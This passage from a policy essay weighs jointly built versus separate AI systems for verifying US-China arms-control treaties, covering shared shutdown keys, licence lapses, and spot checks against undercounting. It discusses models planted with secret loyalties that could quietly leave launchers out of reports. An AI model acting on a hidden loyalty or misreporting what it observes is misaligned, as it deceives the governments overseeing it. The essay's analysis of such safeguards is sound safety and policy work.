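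Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be public so that anyone can check it. This would reassure Beijing about the design, but not about whether the factory had followed it. They consider the hardware feasible, but nobody has built it at scale. Commercial chips already offer some protection of this kind. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, doubts that this protection would survive a determined attack by the United States or China, because its designers did not have such opponents in mind.

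Even perfect keys would not prevent a deadlock, so a great deal depends on what happens when the two governments fail to agree.

| What both governments must approve | What happens if one refuses | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| An update that teaches the system to recognise a new launcher | The old version keeps running | The state that built the launcher |
| A repair to a security flaw | The flaw remains | Anyone who knows how to use it |
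| A yearly renewal of the system's licence | The system stops | A state that expects a bad report |
| A shutdown after a suspected fault | The system keeps running | The state that the fault favours |

Suppose China introduces a launcher that looks like an ordinary lorry. The Americans train an update to recognise it, and China refuses to approve the update, perhaps claiming that it causes false alarms. The old version would keep running, with both keys still in place, but it would slowly become useless against China. A treaty could require China to identify the false alarms and to allow the update if independent testers could not reproduce them, which would give a third party part of the control.

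With a yearly licence, the Americans could respond to such a refusal by letting the licence lapse, which would shut down the whole system. But either government could also shut it down by simply not renewing, which breaks one of the conditions for neutrality. Without the licence, neither government could stop the system alone in an emergency. A project with only two members can't avoid both problems unless it lets someone else decide when to shut the system down.

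Keys also can't prevent a host country from cutting off the electricity. The partners could protect against this by running a complete copy of the system in each country. Restarting either copy would require both keys. A government could still shut down the copy on its own territory, but it would have to do so openly, and the other copy would keep running until it next needed a restart.

### The case for a narrow joint system

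A system that only counts launchers does not have to satisfy every condition perfectly. It can attach the photographs to each report so that people in both capitals can check its claims. Officials in Beijing would not need to trust the system's count of 43 vehicles, because they could count the vehicles in the picture themselves. When the treaty is unclear, the system can describe what the photographs show and leave the verdict to the two governments.

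A narrow task also limits what a hidden loyalty could do. A model that only counts launchers can do little except report a vehicle or leave it out. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such loyalties differ in how many situations set them off and how freely the model can choose what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) expresses most concern about loyalties that are broad in one or both respects, especially in models that do much of the world's office work.

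Each government could also keep its own satellites and analysts. If the joint system failed, both would be about as well informed as before. They would be worse off only if they had come to rely on it and dismissed their own evidence.

A jointly built system might ease the worry that inspectors are spies. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected state check what it has collected. Two governments that had built the equipment together would at least know what it was supposed to record. Daley is not sure that anyone can achieve this separation against a hostile state, and he warns that better AI can extract more secrets from the same harmless-looking data.

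An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley cites this work as proof that shared testing can come before political agreement, though he thinks AI is advancing too fast to wait twenty years.

The weak point is that the system could fail to report launchers. People can check a claim that 43 launchers are present, but they have nothing to check if the system ignores the extra three. The partners could reduce this risk by having people examine random photographs in which the system found nothing, or by parking a few launchers at their own bases to see whether it noticed them.

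The argument is also much stronger for monitoring than for advice. If the system predicted that a sanction would cut a country's exports by a tenth, the governments might need years to check this, and they would never know what would have happened without the sanction. A slight bias towards one side could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. An advisory system would be reasonably safe only where people could check its claims before acting on them, for example if it searched old agreements for clauses both governments might accept.

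### The case for separate systems and mutual inspection

A government that builds its own AI system doesn't have to wonder whether a rival's engineers planted a loyalty in it. It can improve the system without asking permission, and it doesn't have to share its data, chips or training methods. If the United States and China each had their own system, they could inspect each other's bases and argue about the evidence as they do now.

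This would also be closer to what pairs of states normally do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to two-member arms control treaties nearly always inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbade interference with a state's own means of watching the other side, such as spy satellites, were in two-party agreements, and so were all seven bans on hiding things from those means.

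The governments in these figures did not have the option of a shared AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutions used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. A system that watches bases all day is more like an institution's permanent cameras than a visit by a rival's officers, so the historical preference for mutual inspection may be a weaker guide here. That preference still puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks two rivals would prefer a common inspector.

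Rival states have long found it hard to agree on mutual inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley explains, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to tolerate, and the Soviet Union also had to consider what the inspectors might learn. Neither number came from seismology. The two sides disagreed about other things as well, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

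Daley thinks AI could turn this kind of disagreement into a loop. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which gives the other side more doubts. That side's politicians then demand more access, and the inspected state fears spying even more. Separate AI systems could make the loop worse, because each side would know the other's system was searching every inspection record for secrets.

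Harack describes a way to reduce the exposure. A state would run its computations at home and produce a coded record that commits it to the data it used without revealing that data. Later, in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, the other side could run tests on the data and see only the results. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a simpler version, in which they could all inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one of them. They were cooperating, though, and a rival government would probably try much harder to see the private data.

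Treaty-following agents could be part of this arrangement too. China and the United States would each keep its own agents but train them to respect the same text. Each would need to check that the other was using those agents, because a government could pass a forbidden task to an agent in another department or a hidden data centre. Each government would also have to show that every new version of its agents still followed the treaty.

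On balance, separate systems look better for anything that requires judgement or secret information. They avoid the hardest questions about origin and control, and governments have at least some experience of handling the disputes that remain. Separate systems do not give the two sides a common set of facts, but a small jointly built counter could provide one at a modest cost.

The governments could also begin with a small shared office. Daley outlines a technical secretariat, run by both countries, that would compare records of chip use with other evidence and ask for access when the two did not match. A similar office could receive the launcher counts from the American, Chinese and joint systems. If two systems found 43 launchers and the third found 40, the office could ask about the other three, and an inspector could check them in person.
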